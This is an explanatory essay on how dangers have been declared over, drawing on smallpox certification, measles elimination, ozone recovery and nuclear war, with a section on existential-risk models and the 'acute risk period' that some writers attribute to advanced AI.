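# How dangers have been declared over: precedents from smallpox, the ozone layer, nuclear weapons and measles, and what they imply for AI

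## What it means to say that a danger is over

To say that a danger is over is to predict that a harm people once had good reason to fear will remain so unlikely that they can drop some of the measures they took against it. Governments, United Nations agencies and scientific panels have made such claims about infectious diseases and new technologies, and have forecast that the damage to the ozone layer will also end. Some of the claims have held, including the one about smallpox, whose last naturally spread case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. Others have failed, including the one about measles in the United States. CNA's *US loses measles elimination status after nearly three decades* reported that on 17 November 2026 the country lost its status as free of home-grown measles after 26 years.

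People say a danger is "over" in quite different situations. Sometimes an expert body checks the evidence against written criteria and signs a finding. Sometimes scientists forecast an end decades away and measure progress towards it. Sometimes nobody makes a finding, and governments and the public just stop worrying.

### Declaration, forecast and quiet loss of concern

Smallpox is the standard case of a formal declaration. On 8 May 1980 delegates of all 155 member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) accepted two conclusions of an expert commission: the world was free of smallpox, and no evidence suggested that it would return as an endemic disease, meaning one that keeps spreading in a population without being reintroduced from outside. *The Certification of Eradication*, a chapter of the history *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, describes the test behind the finding. In a country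 with active surveillance, at least two years had to pass after the last known case, and independent experts then assessed whether the health service would have noticed a case if one had occurred. This formal finding by an independent body is called certification.

For measles, the same step is called verification, and its criteria also determine when a country loses its measles-free status. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's arm in the Americas, treats measles as endemic again once the same lineage of the virus has circulated in a country for 12 months. PAHO (2025) announced that Canada had lost its status for this reason. The Rio Times' *US and Mexico Lose Measles-Free Status* (2026) reports that an expert commission reached the same finding a year later for the United States, Mexico and Bolivia.

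No one has declared the ozone layer repaired. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light, and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, release chlorine that destroys ozone. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol to control these chemicals in 1987, but CFCs stay in the air for decades, so the end of the danger is still only forecast. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites the 2022 scientific assessment, which projects that under current policies ozone will return to its 1980 values by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

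The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence for or against such a forecast. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, and NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the belt of winds that traps cold air over the Antarctic. NOAA (2026), the US ocean and atmosphere agency, still considers the long-term recovery on track.

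After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, many people came to regard nuclear war as a danger of the past. No commission wrote criteria for that view or tested it against evidence. Thousands of warheads remained, but the relationship between the two governments that held most of them had changed.

These differences matter most when a danger returns or lasts longer than expected. PAHO could withdraw the Americas' measles elimination status because there was a written test and a commission responsible for applying it. Ozone scientists can revise their recovery date, and The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) already gives the 2070s for the Antarctic hole. When a fear has merely faded, there is no finding to withdraw and nobody is responsible for raising the alarm again.

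### Control, elimination, eradication and extinction

Public health has the most exact terms for how completely a danger has ended. Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* sets out a scale that specialists discussed at a workshop in March 1997.

- Control means that deliberate efforts have brought a disease down to a level that people locally accept. The efforts have to continue or the disease comes back. Dowdle's example is diarrhoeal disease.
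- Elimination means that new infections have fallen to zero in a defined area while the agent survives elsewhere. Protective measures have to continue here too, because travellers can bring the infection back. Measles is an example.
- Eradication means that new infections have fallen to zero worldwide and for good, so that health services can stop their measures. Smallpox is the example.
- Extinction means that the agent no longer exists in nature or in any laboratory. Dowdle has no example to offer.

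Dowdle also distinguishes eliminating a disease from eliminating an infection. A country can eliminate neonatal tetanus as a disease, so that no newborns get sick from it, even though the bacterium is still in the country's soil.

For anyone deciding whether to relax precautions, the big step on this scale is from elimination to eradication. A country that has eliminated measles has to keep vaccinating indefinitely, but the world no longer has to vaccinate against smallpox, which has been eradicated. In the technical sense, "eliminated" means only that the infection has stopped spreading in one place and will stay away as long as people keep working to prevent it, though newspaper readers can easily take the word to mean that the danger is over.

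The terms took time to settle and are still not completely settled. Dowdle lists four earlier meanings of "eradication", from the extinction of the pathogen to merely halting transmission in one area. In 1971 a WHO committee held that the word could apply only to a whole continent, since smallpox crossed borders so easily. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a rival proposal from a conference group, which dropped "elimination" and used "regional eradication". Under that proposal, a region could stop its control measures once no risk of importation remained. The Carter Center, a US foundation that runs disease programmes, also lists the much looser target of controlling a disease until it is no longer "a public health problem". For leprosy, that means fewer than one case per 10,000 people, a threshold the Carter Center calls arbitrary.

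Not every disease can be eradicated. In 1993, a task force evaluated more than 80 candidate diseases and judged six of them eradicable. The Rockefeller Foundation's health commission had nominated yellow fever for global eradication in 1915, but in the 1930s researchers realised that the virus also lived in animals, which ended hopes of eradicating it. Even if human cases had fallen to zero, the virus could have survived in those animals.

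### Residual risk, surveillance sensitivity and stand-down

Residual risk is the danger that remains after people have declared a threat over or begun to treat it as over. It is seldom zero, even after eradication. WHO's experts defined the eradication of smallpox as the end of illness caused by variola, the smallpox virus, and deliberately left laboratory stocks out of the definition. They could verify that people had stopped infecting one another, but not what was in every laboratory freezer in the world. In 1978, a year after the last natural case, a smallpox outbreak in Birmingham, England, was linked to experiments at the university's virology laboratory.

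Surveillance sensitivity is the probability that a monitoring system would detect a case, or a violation of a treaty, if one occurred. Without an estimate of it, months in which nothing is detected are not evidence that a danger is over, since a health service that never looks will never find a case. Suppose that a service detects each case with probability *s*, independently of the others. If *n* cases occur, it misses all of them with probability (1 − *s*)^*n*. A service that detects one case in twenty would miss every case in a cluster of ten about 60 per cent of the time, but every case in a chain of a hundred less than 1 per cent of the time.

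Time can therefore make up for poor monitoring, at least for a disease such as smallpox. *The Certification of Eradication* makes the same point without algebra. The virus passes only from person to person, so many hundreds of people would have to fall ill to keep it going for years, and even a mediocre system would find some of them. One objection is that cases are not detected independently, since a hundred cases could all be missed in a valley that no inspector visits. According to the chapter, however, smallpox would soon run out of people to infect in a remote, thinly populated place, while in a town it would produce too many cases to escape notice.

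This reasoning works only for a danger that leaves many small traces. If a danger strikes rarely and all at once, a long period without it is much weaker evidence that it is over. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent in every year, there would still be about a 70 per cent chance of getting from 1991 to 2026 without one.

A stand-down is the withdrawal of protective measures, money or attention after a danger seems to be over. It is usually the practical purpose of declaring a danger over. Certifying smallpox eradication allowed governments to end routine vaccination of whole populations and the vaccination requirement for international travellers, both of which were expensive. But a stand-down can also happen without a decision. PAHO ties measles elimination to two-dose vaccine coverage of at least 95 per cent in every community. Coverage among American kindergarten children fell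 from 95.2 per cent in 2019–2020 to 92.4 per cent in 2025–2026, according to CDC figures cited by The Rio Times.

### Declaring too early and declaring too late

A danger can be declared over too early or too late. If the declaration comes too early, people lower their guard, the harm returns to a population that has given up its protection, and people will trust the next assurance from the same source less. Dowdle warns that a failed eradication programme damages credibility, uses up resources and lowers the self-confidence of health workers, and a false declaration of success would presumably do at least as much damage. A late declaration is harder to notice because no outbreak exposes it, but it keeps money and staff tied up in protection against something that no longer exists, when they could have gone to diseases that still kill.

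To compare the two errors, let *q* be the probability that the danger persists, *L* the loss if people drop their protection while the danger persists, and *c* the cost of keeping the protection for one more year. Dropping it now carries an expected loss of *qL*, while keeping it costs *c*. On these terms, a judge should declare the danger over only when *q* is smaller than *c*/*L*. If the loss would be a thousand times the cost of another year of protection, the judge should wait until *q* is below one in a thousand.

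The comparison assumes that the protection works for as long as it lasts and that the two quantities being compared can be measured on one scale. The second assumption is often disputed. The comparison also shows why reversibility matters, because if people can restore protection quickly after a mistake, *L* is smaller and weaker evidence is enough.

In Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, health workers discovered smallpox outbreaks between 10 and 34 weeks after they thought transmission had stopped. Declaring the disease gone after only two months would have been a mistake in all three countries. WHO's rule of waiting two years left a wide margin, and *The Certification of Eradication* concedes that the choice of two years was arbitrary. After the success in the Indian subcontinent, WHO's smallpox staff believed that one year would be enough where surveillance had stayed active. They still waited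 two years, accepting the delay to reduce the chance of a false declaration.

A later reversal doesn't always mean that a danger was declared over too early. The finding in 2000 that measles had been eliminated from the United States may well have been correct at the time. Elimination depends on continued vaccination, so a country that has achieved it can later lose it.

### Why writers on AI ask the question

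Some writers on artificial intelligence ask the same question about a danger that has not yet struck. They fear that AI systems more capable than people could destroy civilisation, and they call the time in which this could happen, because protection is inadequate, the acute risk period. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, used the phrase in a fundraising post of December 2017. MIRI (2017) argued that to reach a good long-run future, humanity would need a stable period in which to work out what it wants. It would have to end the acute risk period first, since irreversible decisions made under time pressure would probably go badly. To end it, some actor would probably need a new protective technology, developed with the help of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. *Two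 clarifications about “Strategic Background”* later explained that most of this described what AGI developers and the world would need to do, and was not MIRI's own organisational plan. A short entry on LessWrong, a discussion site, defines the period more broadly, as the part of history in which it is possible to destroy all of civilisation, whether by nuclear war or by AI. The entry is labelled a stub and says that no earlier write-up could be found. It also places the end of the period much later, when humanity has spread across the stars and no single act could destroy everyone. Either ending would have to lead to what the philosopher Toby Ord calls existential security, a state in which the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. MIRI's post gives no test for whether the period has ended.

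### The cases and where they stand

Authorities have also had to settle on such tests, or do without them, for other dangers, including Ebola, recombinant DNA (made by joining genetic material from different organisms) and one of the three types of poliovirus.

| Danger | Who judged it over | When | By what test | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | An expert commission; WHO's member states accepted its finding | 8 May 1980 | At least two years without a known case, under active surveillance | No natural case since 1977; laboratory stocks of the virus remain |
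| Ebola in West Africa | WHO | 2015–2016, country by country | 42 days without a new case | The virus persists in nature, and other outbreaks have followed |
| Wild poliovirus type 2 | A global certification commission | September 2015 | No detection since 1999 | The wild virus has not returned; strains descended from the oral vaccine have caused outbreaks |
| Ozone depletion | Nobody yet; WMO and the UN Environment Programme sponsor the assessments | Forecast for about 2040 to 2066, depending on the region | Return to 1980 ozone values | Recovery on track despite a large Antarctic hole in 2026 |
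| Recombinant DNA | US National Institutes of Health, which relaxed its own rules | In steps from the late 1970s | Expert review and experience, with no fixed end point | Rules remain, in a looser form |
| Nuclear war | Nobody formally | After 1991 | None | Several states still hold nuclear weapons |
| Measles in the United States | US health authorities; PAHO later withdrew the status | 2000 | No continuous spread of one virus lineage for 12 months | Status lost on 17 November 2026 |

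## Choosing the end state and the risk it leaves

Before anyone can test whether a danger is over, someone has to choose the end state, which is the condition that would count as over. Choosing it also means deciding how much risk people will live with afterwards. That risk can be zero, back at an earlier baseline, low and stable, or still falling.

### Four kinds of end state

Zero is the easiest end state to define. WHO chose it for smallpox infections, and health authorities in the Americas chose it for the endemic spread of measles. But a danger that depends on knowledge can't be reduced to zero, because even if governments dismantled every nuclear warhead, physicists would still know how to build one.

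A return to a baseline suits harms that people can measure against an earlier record, as ozone scientists do with 1980 values. It avoids having to decide how much risk is acceptable in the abstract, but it means accepting whatever danger existed at the time of the baseline. For an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, the obvious baseline is the risk from nature alone. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad cites Toby Ord's estimates that the risk is about one in ten thousand over the next century from natural causes and one in six this century from all causes together. On those figures, returning to the natural baseline would mean cutting the risk by a factor of about 1,700.

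Public health calls a low and stable risk "control". Most people have treated nuclear war in roughly this way since 1991, except that no one wrote down the level of risk. Over long periods, a risk that keeps falling is much better than one that stays low and stable.

### How a constant risk adds up

Suppose a catastrophe has the same chance *q* of happening each year. (In the earlier comparison of early and late declarations, *q* was the probability that a danger persists.) The chance of getting through *T* years without it is (1 − *q*)^*T*, so the chance that it happens in those years is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*T*.

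| Annual risk | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years | Over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

When *q* is small, the total risk depends almost entirely on *q* multiplied by *T*. If *q* falls to a tenth, the same total risk therefore takes about ten times as long to accumulate. If *q* stays constant at any level above zero, the total risk approaches certainty as *T* grows.

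The 0.1 per cent figure comes from the Stern Review, a 2007 report on the economics of climate change, which used it to give less weight to the future because humanity might not survive to see it. The forum post *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?* describes it as an upper bound adopted for modelling. In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Matthew Rendall calculates that a constant rate would mean a 99.3 per cent chance of extinction within 5,000 years and less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000. Rendall finds the figure for one century plausible but the chances of surviving the longer periods much too low.

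Nobody knows the annual rate. Rendall cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. Suppose that annual rates of 0.1 and 0.01 per cent are equally likely to be right. The chance of surviving 10,000 years is then the average of the two survival chances, about 18 per cent. Averaging the two rates first would give 0.4 per cent. Over long periods, the lower rate accounts for nearly all of the chance of survival, so a modest doubt about a high constant rate greatly raises that chance.

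Years without a catastrophe could hardly confirm a risk this low. At 0.1 per cent a year, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of going 3,000 years without one, so an authority that chose this end state would have to base its case on the causes of the danger rather than on that record.

If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves every century, the total risk over all time can't exceed 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, which adds up to 20 per cent. The actual figure is a little under 19 per cent. But a slower decline can still make catastrophe certain in the long run. If the risk in each century were 10 per cent divided by the century's number (10, 5, 3.3, …), the sum would grow without limit. To keep the total risk below 100 per cent, the risk has to fall fast enough for the sum of all the century risks to be finite.

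### Existential security

Ord's existential security is an end state of the fourth kind. In *The Precipice* (2020), he wants humanity to treat the total existential risk over its whole future as a budget that each generation uses sparingly, but he does not ask for the risk to reach zero. In his example, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average if the risk stayed at 1 per cent a century. If the risk started there but fell by a tenth every century, humanity would have a better than 90 per cent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

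Ord divides the work into getting out of immediate danger and building safeguards that last. Only the first resembles what people usually mean when they declare a danger over. He thinks keeping the risk falling may be easier than it sounds, because knowledge and institutions built in one century also protect the next, and because new dangerous technologies may stop appearing. A very low constant risk could also be enough if the future has a natural end, such as the death of the last stars. An annual risk of one in 100 trillion, kept up for a trillion years, adds up to a total risk of about 1 per cent.

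In 2020 the political scientist Nathan Sears used the same term differently, to mean a security policy centred on the survival of humanity. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) fear that under such a policy a global security elite, working within existing hierarchies, would define humanity and its safety and present its own interests as everyone's. Their objection also bears on Ord's version, because someone would have to manage the risk budget for all future generations, and many people might refuse the measures that would lower the risk most. Hobson and Corry give the example of worldwide surveillance, which they think Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" leads to.

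### The time of perils

Whether existential security is attainable depends on what Thorstad calls the "time of perils hypothesis", the view that existential risk will stay high for several centuries but will drop to a low level if humanity survives them. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined that many civilisations discover science, gain the power to destroy themselves, and then either learn to limit what people may do with it or perish. He called this passage the time of perils. The acute risk period that writers on AI describe is a version of this hypothesis confined to one technology.

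Thorstad examines how the hypothesis affects an argument about priorities. Many philosophers hold that existential risk is very high, and he uses 20 per cent a century as a working figure. Many also hold that reducing this risk is astronomically valuable, far more so than fighting poverty or disease. Thorstad argues that in most cases the first belief undermines the second, even though it seems to support it.

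### Thorstad's argument

He starts from a simple model, which Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century has the same value *v* and the same risk *r*, and every existential catastrophe is an extinction, after which there is no more value. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)^*i*. The expected value of the future, meaning its value weighted by the chance that people live to enjoy it, is therefore

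*v*[(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

The whole future is worth only four centuries if the risk is 20 per cent a century, but 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

If someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, without affecting any later century, the chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. If humanity survives, it gets this century's value, *v*, plus the expected value of later centuries, *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, for a total of *v*/*r*. The expected gain from cutting the risk is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

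The value of halving this century's risk does not depend on how high the risk is. Halving it from 20 to 10 per cent is worth half a century of human life, and so is halving it from 2 to 1 per cent. Halving a higher risk removes more of it, but the higher risk also shortens the future that is saved, and the two effects cancel exactly. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth no more than *v*.

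Thorstad then tries assumptions that are more favourable to his opponents. If the value of a century grows in proportion to its number, the cut is worth *fv*/*r*, so cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth is worth half a century. If the value grows with the square of its number, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries, compared with 49,950 when the risk is 0.2 per cent. He also considers an action that lowers the risk by a tenth in every future century, which is worth only five-ninths of a century when the risk is 20 per cent. In all these variants, the action is worth less when the risk is higher.

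A time of perils changes the result. Let the high risk *r* last for *N* centuries and then fall to a lower level *r*ₗ for good. The future after the peril is worth *v*(1 − *r*ₗ)/*r*ₗ, by the same formula as before. Cutting this century's risk by the fraction *f* is now worth

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N*−1) × *v*(1 − *r*ₗ)/*r*ₗ.

The first term covers the perilous centuries and can never exceed *v*. Any astronomical value has to come from the second, which grows roughly in proportion to 1/*r*ₗ and shrinks by a fifth for every extra century of peril when *r* is 20 per cent. Thorstad calculates what a one-tenth cut in this century's risk is worth, in units of *v*:

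| Later risk per century | Peril lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

(Thorstad's text mistakenly gives 160 as the value for a later risk of 0.1 per cent. The formula gives 16.) A drop from 20 per cent to 1 per cent a century would seem like a triumph to people living through it, but it leaves the cut worth less than two centuries. The later risk in the bottom row is one in ten thousand, which is Ord's estimate for natural causes alone, so reaching it would require eliminating almost all human-made risk.

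The length of the peril affects how much it makes sense to spend on surviving it. Thorstad gives the example of a person with a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend, who has good reason to spend heavily on surviving it. If the danger lasted all year, that person would almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

### What could bring the risk down

Defending the hypothesis therefore requires a mechanism strong enough to cause such a drop soon. Thorstad examines three proposed mechanisms.

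Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, and Ord lists virtues that civilisation as a whole might acquire, including patience and unity. Thorstad replies that at least two countries already hold more than 15 per cent of the world's people, and many hold 5 per cent. Uniting the world would give each of these governments at most twenty times as many people to represent, so reducing the risk would be at most twenty times as important to it. This argument seems hasty, since unity would also remove rivalries that are themselves a source of danger. But Thorstad is right that neither writer explains how humanity would acquire these virtues in time.

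In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, as people grow richer, further consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so an ideally run society would move labour and research into safety until the risk fell towards zero. Thorstad counts this among the best arguments available. His main objection is that the model ties risk to consumption, while the people most worried about extinction tie it to technology. Safety research can also add to the danger, since a device for deflecting asteroids from the Earth could steer one towards it. Real societies underspend on safety because each country would rather leave the cost to others.

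The third proposal is to settle other planets. This would protect people against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but those make up a tiny part of the one-in-six risk that Ord estimates. An engineered disease or a hostile AI could also reach settlers on Mars.

Thorstad concluded in a 2022 working paper that the time of perils hypothesis is probably false. In the later journal version, he concluded only that the arguments for it are inconclusive, and his objections establish no more than that.

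### The replies and the question of AI

Thorstad does not assess whether advanced AI might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage every other risk. He raises the possibility in a footnote but says the question is too difficult to treat in one paper. Some of his critics consider this a serious gap, since many people believe in a time of perils because of what they expect from AI.

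Rendall's reply relies on Owen Cotton-Barratt's distinction between state risks and transition risks. A state risk, such as nuclear war or an asteroid strike, lasts as long as people are exposed to it, so the total risk grows with time. A transition risk comes from passing through a change and ends once the change is complete. A state risk of 20 per cent a century adds up to an 89 per cent chance of catastrophe over ten centuries, while a transition risk of 20 per cent stays at 20 per cent however long the future lasts. Rendall regards the arrival of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as mainly a transition. Superintelligence may also turn out to be impossible, and whether it is possible does not change from century to century.

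Researchers who build on Ord's model have also moved away from assuming a constant risk. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* extends the model partly because the older version could not represent anything that happens in less than a century, such as the arrival of advanced AI. In a related discussion, *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, one participant agrees that risk is unlikely to stay constant over long eras and favours a time-of-perils model in which it decays.

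Rendall adds that the argument works even if nobody is sure of a safe future. He puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. In the best case in Thorstad's table, the cut in risk is worth 160 centuries, so a 5 per cent chance of that value is worth eight centuries. That is about 80 times the value of the same cut in the simple model, but hardly astronomical unless the later risk is lower still or future centuries are worth far more than this one. Rendall gives little support for his estimate. When a reader asked why he had not chosen 0.5 or 50 per cent, he answered that it was his subjective judgement.

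The reply is weakest in assuming that the danger from AI would end with the transition. The arrival of nuclear weapons was also a one-time transition, but the risk of their use has lasted ever since. Rendall concedes that some risk from AI might persist too, unless a benign system gained a permanent advantage over all its competitors. Without that, people who survived the arrival of superintelligence would still face a risk every year, and even a small annual risk would add up over a long enough future.

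## Proving that a disease is gone: the certification of smallpox

It was hard to prove that WHO had reached its goal of zero smallpox infections, since nobody can examine everyone on Earth for a rash. Between 1973 and 1979 WHO's Smallpox Eradication unit, the small team in Geneva that coordinated the campaign, developed a way to prove it from indirect evidence. The fullest account is WHO's own history of the campaign. It is an insider's account, since its lead author, the Australian scientist Frank Fenner, also chaired the commission that gave the final verdict, but it records many of the procedure's failures.

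### From vaccination to transmission

In 1962 WHO's Director-General proposed that a country could consider smallpox eradicated if it had no cases for three years after the end of a satisfactory vaccination programme. *The Certification of Eradication* suggests that he probably took the three years from the rules for malaria. The criterion depended partly on how well a country had vaccinated, but good coverage does not show that a virus has stopped spreading. In 1967 a WHO scientific group replaced it with a criterion based on transmission. An expert committee restated the new criterion in 1971, and WHO used it until the end of the eradication programme.

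The new test required at least two years without a known case and surveillance good enough to have found one. The committee believed that a reasonably effective service would find any remaining outbreak within 12 months, so two years gave it twice the time it should need. Imported cases did not restart the count if health workers contained them, and the final commission treated the 1978 laboratory infection in Birmingham the same way.

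The test relied on finding people who were visibly ill. That was enough for smallpox because infections without symptoms were rare and did not lead to further cases, the virus did not lie dormant in survivors, and no known animal carried it. The same test would not work for tuberculosis or plague.

Because a longer wait can make up for weaker surveillance, the interval between the last case and certification varied widely.

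| Place | Last known endemic case | Certified | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| South America | April 1971 | August 1973 | 2 years 4 months |
| Indonesia | January 1972 | April 1974 | 2 years 3 months |
| Western Africa | May 1970 | April 1976 | 6 years |
| Botswana | November 1973 | March 1979 | 5 years 4 months |
| Somalia | October 1977 | October 1979 | 2 years |
| China | 1961, on the evidence available in 1979 | December 1979 | 18 years |

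In western Africa, surveillance had been intensive for two years and had then largely lapsed. The experts who certified the region looked at how quickly its health services had detected other rare diseases. Local staff had noticed outbreaks of illnesses such as Lassa fever within six months, and the national authorities had heard of them within a year. The region had gone six years without smallpox, much longer than it had taken for these outbreaks to be detected and reported.

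### The search methods and the errors they guarded against

Before outside experts arrived, each country's health authorities wrote a report on how they had looked for smallpox. The report first described routine reporting, including how many of the reports due from clinics had come in.

Waiting for patients to come to clinics would miss people who live far away, so mobile teams searched the places where unreported smallpox was most likely, such as border areas and the villages of the last known outbreaks. They usually tried to cover communities with at least 20 to 25 per cent of the country's population. The last countries to eliminate the disease searched house by house, completing each nationwide round in three to four weeks. Since searchers might skip villages or do careless work, other staff revisited a random sample of the places they had visited.

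Pockmark surveys could reveal outbreaks that everyone had missed. About 70 per cent of people who survived Asian variola major, the severe form of smallpox, had permanent facial scars. If five children had survived an unreported outbreak, the chance that none of them was scarred would be 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 per cent. The real figure would be somewhat higher, since very young children scarred less often. The age of the youngest scarred child also gave a rough date for the last outbreak. Surveyors examined children up to 15, and some of these had lived through the years when smallpox was common, so supervisors had reason to doubt the work of a team that found no scars at all.

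Malawi reported its last smallpox case in December 1969, according to "Certification of 29 Countries in Africa and Asia" in *Smallpox and Its Eradication*. In April 1972, a WHO epidemiologist, Ziaul Islam, found 48 people in a remote southern area with pockmarks from an outbreak that the health service had missed. They had been infected between April 1970 and February 1971. The virus had kept spreading for up to 14 months after the supposed last case, much longer than the gaps of 10 to 34 weeks in Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria.

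A later team in the same area found a scarred girl and two other possible cases, all said to date from September 1972. Investigators never settled what had happened, but they concluded that villagers' memories of the year were unreliable. The experts who certified Malawi in March 1978 noted that even 1972 was more than five years earlier. But if 1972 was right, a certificate issued two years after the last reported case would have been false.

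Pockmarks revealed few past cases where the milder variola minor had circulated. In Somalia, researchers found five or more facial scars in only 7 per cent of patients a year after recovery. At that rate, there is about a 70 per cent chance that none of five survivors would have such scars. Health workers therefore looked for chickenpox, which doctors could confuse with variola minor. A service that found many chickenpox cases would probably have found smallpox too, and laboratory tests could show whether any of the "chickenpox" was really smallpox.

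WHO sent the specimens to laboratories in Atlanta and Moscow, which tested 288 in 1974 and 4,650 in 1978. They found no smallpox virus after October 1977. Smallpox and Its Eradication reports that the laboratories detected the virus in a very high proportion of genuine smallpox cases. They could positively identify chickenpox in only about a quarter of the specimens from several countries, which the book attributes to chickenpox virus particles often breaking up on the journey. Smallpox particles were much sturdier.

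Rumour registers kept suspicious reports from getting lost. India introduced them in 1974, and health offices there eventually listed every case of fever with a rash so that qualified staff could investigate it. WHO opened an international register in 1978. Unofficial information had already proved useful in 1971, when an American epidemiologist watching television news recognised smallpox among refugees in a camp in West Bengal. Neither the government nor WHO had known about the outbreaks there.

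Rewards helped uncover cases that officials were deliberately hiding. Local officials in Indonesia had hidden cases because they feared punishment, and in parts of India a health officer who reported a case risked being transferred for having vaccinated badly. By offering a reward, the government showed that it wanted to hear about cases, and junior staff who wanted the money bypassed their superiors to report them. Supervisors could also use the reward to check the searches, because householders who had never heard of it had probably not been visited. In 1978 WHO offered US$1,000 for a confirmed case spread from person to person. Reports came in from as far as France and the United States, but nobody collected the money.

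### Outside judges

Certification was meant to let governments stop vaccinating against smallpox, so it had to convince people who had not taken part in the campaign. Because national authorities and WHO both had an interest in announcing success, WHO's smallpox eradication unit asked international commissions of scientists and health officials to judge the evidence.

The first commission, for South America in 1973, did this badly. The Brazilian government insisted that its secretary of public health be the chairman, although Brazil was the main country under examination. The unit gave the commission no detailed plan, and the commissioners reviewed the records rather superficially. They then recommended that routine vaccination continue as before.

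In 1974 the unit invited Australia and Malaysia to nominate members of the commission for Indonesia, since undetected smallpox there would threaten those two countries most. When they arrived, one nominee had heard rumours of cases in northern Sumatra, and the other thought the disease was almost certainly still present in the slums of Jakarta. The unit welcomed their doubts, which would make any agreement from them more convincing. An Indonesian official also served on the commission, but later commissions included nationals of the country under review only in special circumstances.

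Commissioners could spare only three or four weeks, far too little time to search a country themselves, so they audited the national report by questioning health workers, checking local records and carrying out small surveys. They chose which villages to visit and concentrated on places with poor documentation or unusual risks. They could then either conclude that smallpox was gone or specify the further measures that would satisfy them.

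*Certification by International Commissions*, in *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, reports that nine international commissions took part in the certifications of 1973 to 1977 and another 11 met in 1978 and 1979. In all, 76 experts from 48 countries served on them. In October 1977 WHO convened 17 experts to decide what evidence the rest of the world should provide. Early in 1978 most of them became members of the new Global Commission for the Certification of Smallpox Eradication.

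WHO identified 79 countries that needed special examination. International commissions certified 63 of them, and the Global Commission judged the other 16 from expert visits or detailed reports. For the rest of the world, the Global Commission accepted signed statements from 121 countries and territories saying they had had no smallpox for at least two years.

The Global Commission was not fully independent of the eradication campaign. Its members included D. A. Henderson, who had headed the Smallpox Eradication unit until 1977, and Abdullahi Deria, who had directed Somalia's campaign. Henderson's successor, Isao Arita, served as its secretary, and the unit drafted the Commission's final report with a consultant's help. Having many outsiders involved made a convenient verdict less likely, but the people who had run the campaign still prepared much of the evidence.

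### Nomads, refugees and war in the Horn of Africa

The last places with smallpox were among the hardest to search. Ethiopia's last known case was in August 1976 in the Ogaden, a desert region of about 1.4 million people, most of them Somali-speaking nomads. The world's last natural case was in Somalia, where Ali Maow Maalin developed a rash on 26 October 1977. Both countries had variola minor. Studies in the Ogaden had shown that it could keep spreading for many months in fairly small groups, so WHO could not assume that it would die out in a thinly populated area.

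In July 1977 the Somali army invaded the Ogaden, and Ethiopian health workers had to stop their searches there until March 1978. *The Completion of Global Certification* describes how WHO searched from both sides of the front line. On the Ethiopian side, teams searched and vaccinated in a belt along the edge of the desert. They investigated 348 suspected cases and found no smallpox. From the Somali side, WHO recruited former employees of the Ethiopian programme who were still in the occupied area. These searchers had gone unpaid since the invasion, and they probably exaggerated the number of rumours to stay in work. Checking the extra rumours took investigators time, but exaggeration was a safer error than concealing cases.

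In late 1977, the rebel movement controlling the area allowed WHO staff to enter. An Egyptian epidemiologist, Mohamed El Naggar, then supervised 20 searchers who visited 33,000 houses. Independent assessors found that the searchers had reached 94.6 per cent of their assigned houses.

One specimen, taken from a patient in the Ogaden in July 1977, remained unexplained. It contained a few pox particles, but no virus grew from it in the laboratory. Reused vaccination needles had contaminated other specimens from the area with vaccine virus, so contamination was a likely explanation, but investigators could not examine the patient again. Searches in the district from August 1977 to March 1978 found no smallpox.

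Across Ethiopia, the first system of repeated visits worked poorly because local teams visited some farmers' associations several times and others only once or not at all. After two experts visited in 1978, WHO and the government replaced the repeated visits with one thorough search. Between November 1978 and April 1979, searchers visited 20,322 of the country's 20,828 farmers' associations, reaching about two-thirds of the population directly or through neighbours.

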